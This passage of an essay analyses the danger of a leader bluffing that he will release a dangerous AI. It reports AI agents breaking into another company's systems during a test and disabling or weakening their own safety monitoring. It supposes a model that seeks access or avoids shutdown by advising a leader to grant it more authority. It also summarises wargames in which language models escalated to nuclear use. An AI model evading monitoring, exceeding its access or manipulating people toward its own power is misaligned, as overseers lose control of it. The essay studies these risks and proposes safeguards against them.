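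AI developers have already misjudged limits of this kind. Since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI has discovered several similar incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, which wanted everyone to believe that its models were under control, a leader staging a display would want his rivals to doubt that his AI was. That gives him a reason to weaken the controls that outsiders can see.

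Subordinates could also take the pose as an order. In 1170 four knights murdered Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, after King Henry II raged about him at court, and Henry may never have meant them to. Some American commanders went beyond the White House's orders during the 1969 alert. A leader can't safely tell everyone that he is pretending, because one leak would ruin the bluff. Engineers he tells to prepare the AI for release may therefore really prepare it, and an ambitious official may go further to please him. Some subordinates may be AI agents, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

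### When a rival attacks or calls the bluff

A rival that believes the threat may try to destroy the AI before the leader can release it. The leader might then have only hours to decide whether to use the AI or lose it. He could copy it to computers abroad, or lift its restrictions so that it could help defend the country, even if he had never intended to do either.

No government appears to have attacked an AI project to prevent a release. The nearest parallel is Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iran had threatened for years to close the strait if attacked, and did so after the United States and Israel attacked. Iran can reopen the strait, but a leader might be unable to recall an AI that had spread to other countries.

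The rival might also attack by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute the scare partly to a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials had fed it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions.

A rival that doubts the threat may refuse to comply, and the leader then has to choose between his reputation and his safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even vague nuclear threats create a "commitment trap", because voters would punish a leader who let an enemy ignore such a threat. In later survey experiments, Michal Smetana and two colleagues found that Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not vague ones. Khrushchev escaped the trap over Berlin, as did Nixon over Vietnam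 in 1969.

A leader may find it harder to back away from an AI threat than from a nuclear one, because carrying it out looks less suicidal. Suppose he counts the damage to his reputation from backing down as a loss of 50, and a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Firing missiles at a nuclear power would almost certainly cause the catastrophe, so he backs down. But if he thinks releasing his AI has only a 3% chance of causing one, the average loss is 30, and he does better to go ahead. He could also try a compromise, such as giving the AI somewhat more access. Nixon kept control of his bombers when he chose the alert over the attack he had threatened, but a leader who gives a dangerous AI even somewhat more access might lose control of it.

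### Advisers and rivals who follow the example

A leader who plays the madman for years also has a reason to dismiss cautious officials, because they make the act less convincing, and others will leave on their own. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, resigned in August 1938 because he expected an attack on Czechoslovakia to bring a war that Germany would lose. The Munich agreement the next month made his warnings look mistaken. Hitler probably meant his threat, however, and there is no well-documented case of a mere pose filling a government with reckless people.

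The nearest parallel involving AI is the Pentagon's haste to adopt it. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda to speed up its use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means an AI doesn't reliably do what its operators want. He also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

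Hegseth had ordinary reasons for hurrying, since rivals are also adopting military AI and official reviews can be needlessly slow. Nothing suggests he wanted rivals to think he was mad. But a department that pushes out people who object to haste will have fewer left who would oppose releasing a dangerous AI.

Rivals may also copy a pose that seems to work. Trump and Kim traded wild threats in 2017. In 2019, two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need its own automated response system based on AI, similar to the Soviet "dead hand". They were mainly worried that new weapons would leave too little time to respond to an attack, so their proposal wasn't an imitation of a madman.

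In the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the public who read about an automated threat were more willing to spend money on defense, and less willing to give up nuclear weapons, than those who read about a vague threat. Arming in response is milder than imitation, but it could still make the next crisis more dangerous.

### An AI that encourages the pose

The AI might gain from the pose. If its makers had accidentally trained it to seek access or avoid being shut down, it could advise the leader that giving it more authority would make him look more frightening. This might be sound bargaining advice, so he would have trouble telling whose interests it served.

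There is no documented case of an AI doing this to a government, but the opportunity is growing for ordinary reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks.

An AI with no aims of its own could still lead a government to act recklessly by giving it reckless advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of imaginary nuclear powers in a crisis. The two powers in each game were loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games over 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public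 signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, anything from an alert to a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

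The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. If a display of dangerous AI exceeded its limits, a rival might not be able to tell that it was an accident either. But Payne wrote the accidents into the rules, so the games can't show how often real ones would happen.

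Gemini came closest to a madman strategy. It treated unpredictability as a strategy in its written reasoning on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." After an accidental escalation in another, it planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was. Its opponents found it hard to predict, but it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won 8 and GPT-5.2 won 6.

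The design encouraged some of this behavior. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. The side that acted more aggressively on a given turn also tended to gain territory, so restraint was often a disadvantage. Still, GPT-5.2 played under the same descriptions and rules without ever treating unpredictability as a strategy, so differences between the models mattered too.

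None of this shows how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but very little about nuclear crises between people. They suspect that models escalate because strategists have written far more about making threats than about accepting defeat, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A real leader also has allies, generals and a family who might die. The sample was also small, and newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

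Other tests suggest that a model's advice depends heavily on how the question is asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. But when asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

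*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which launching a nuclear strike is always the winning move. Some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. These results are a good reason not to rely on language models in a crisis, but they aren't evidence that any model wanted to be released.

### How small risks add up

There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of a release. Suppose, for illustration, that each crisis in which a leader adopts the pose has a 2% chance of ending in a real release. The chance of getting through ten such crises without a release is then 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one release is about 18%.

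This assumes that the risk stays the same, but the leader might give the AI more access each time to keep the threat effective. If the chance of release rose by one percentage point per crisis, from 2% in the first to 11% in the tenth, the chance of at least one release would be about 49%. If it stayed at 2% per crisis but a rival copied him and ran the same risk each time, the chance of at least one release across the ten crises would be about 33%.

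A release need not end in catastrophe. If one release in ten did, a 2% risk of release per crisis would mean a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, or about 2% over ten crises. A leader who would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe would then lose only 2 per crisis on average, and might accept that for a concession worth 20. But other countries would share the catastrophe and not the concession, so the gamble could be terrible for them even if it looked sensible to the leader.

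### Why a pose might remain a pose

A leader can bluff in words alone. When Putin announced a special alert of his nuclear forces in February 2022, American officials soon said they had seen no noticeable change in those forces. A leader could boast about his AI while his engineers kept it in a sealed building. Schelling observed that nations also back out of threats they meant when they made them. This is probably the best reason to think that most poses would end harmlessly. But verbal threats are also the easiest to ignore, and a leader whose boasts have failed may decide he needs to back them up with a demonstration.

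Officials can refuse to carry out a release order. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. An engineer who thought an order to release an AI was mad might similarly stall. Petrov could do this because the system relied on a person to pass on the warning. A leader who wanted his threat to look automatic would try to remove such people.

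Fear of losing control may restrain the leader himself. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of an upcoming model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because some of its unreleased models were misaligned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I think it is a good time to slow down," in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. A head of government who had seen the same evidence might be just as cautious. But he would have to hide his caution from his rivals, and the officials who needed to know about it might not learn of it either.

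Historians also disagree about how often leaders cause disasters that nobody chose. The classic example is the crisis of July 1914. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance depends on the possibility of such accidents. The historian Marc Trachtenberg warned strategists about the danger of reasoning about them in the abstract. His warning applies even more strongly to AI, where each of these paths to a release is plausible but none has a complete precedent.

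### What would lower the risk

The most direct safeguard against accidents and overeager subordinates is to require several people's consent before anyone deploys a dangerous AI. American missile crews need more than one officer to launch, although the president alone can give the order. For AI, the rule would have to cover partial steps, such as connecting the system to a new network or turning off its monitoring, because the step that finally releases it may not look like a release. The rule would work better if the leader could not quickly replace the people who must consent.

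A rule that lets officials block a release weakens the leader's threat, since rivals who know about the rule will doubt that he can carry the threat out. This gives him a reason to abolish the rule or keep it secret. Secrecy would preserve both the bluff and the officials' control, but a rival who didn't know about the rule might attack to prevent a release that the officials would have blocked.

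Crisis communication could help with that. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. Governments could use a similar channel to explain an exercise in advance, or to warn each other quickly if an AI escaped. But a leader who has spent months hinting that his AI might get loose will have trouble convincing anyone that it escaped by accident and that he needs their help.

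Some governments have already promised to limit what AI can control. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover an AI that runs cyberattacks or designs its own successors, and a rival can't easily check whether a government is keeping them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has used the company's alignment research blog to call for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

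Physical limits would be easier to verify than promises about how an AI will behave. Inspectors could check, for example, that the computers running it have no outside connection and that weapons need a separate, human-operated switch. They would have to return often, because someone could add a connection in minutes or copy the AI to another site.

A leader who insisted on posing could reduce the danger without anyone's cooperation by using a harmless system for the display and keeping the capable one switched off. He would risk embarrassment if a spy found out, and a rival might still attack, but the display itself could not release a dangerous AI.
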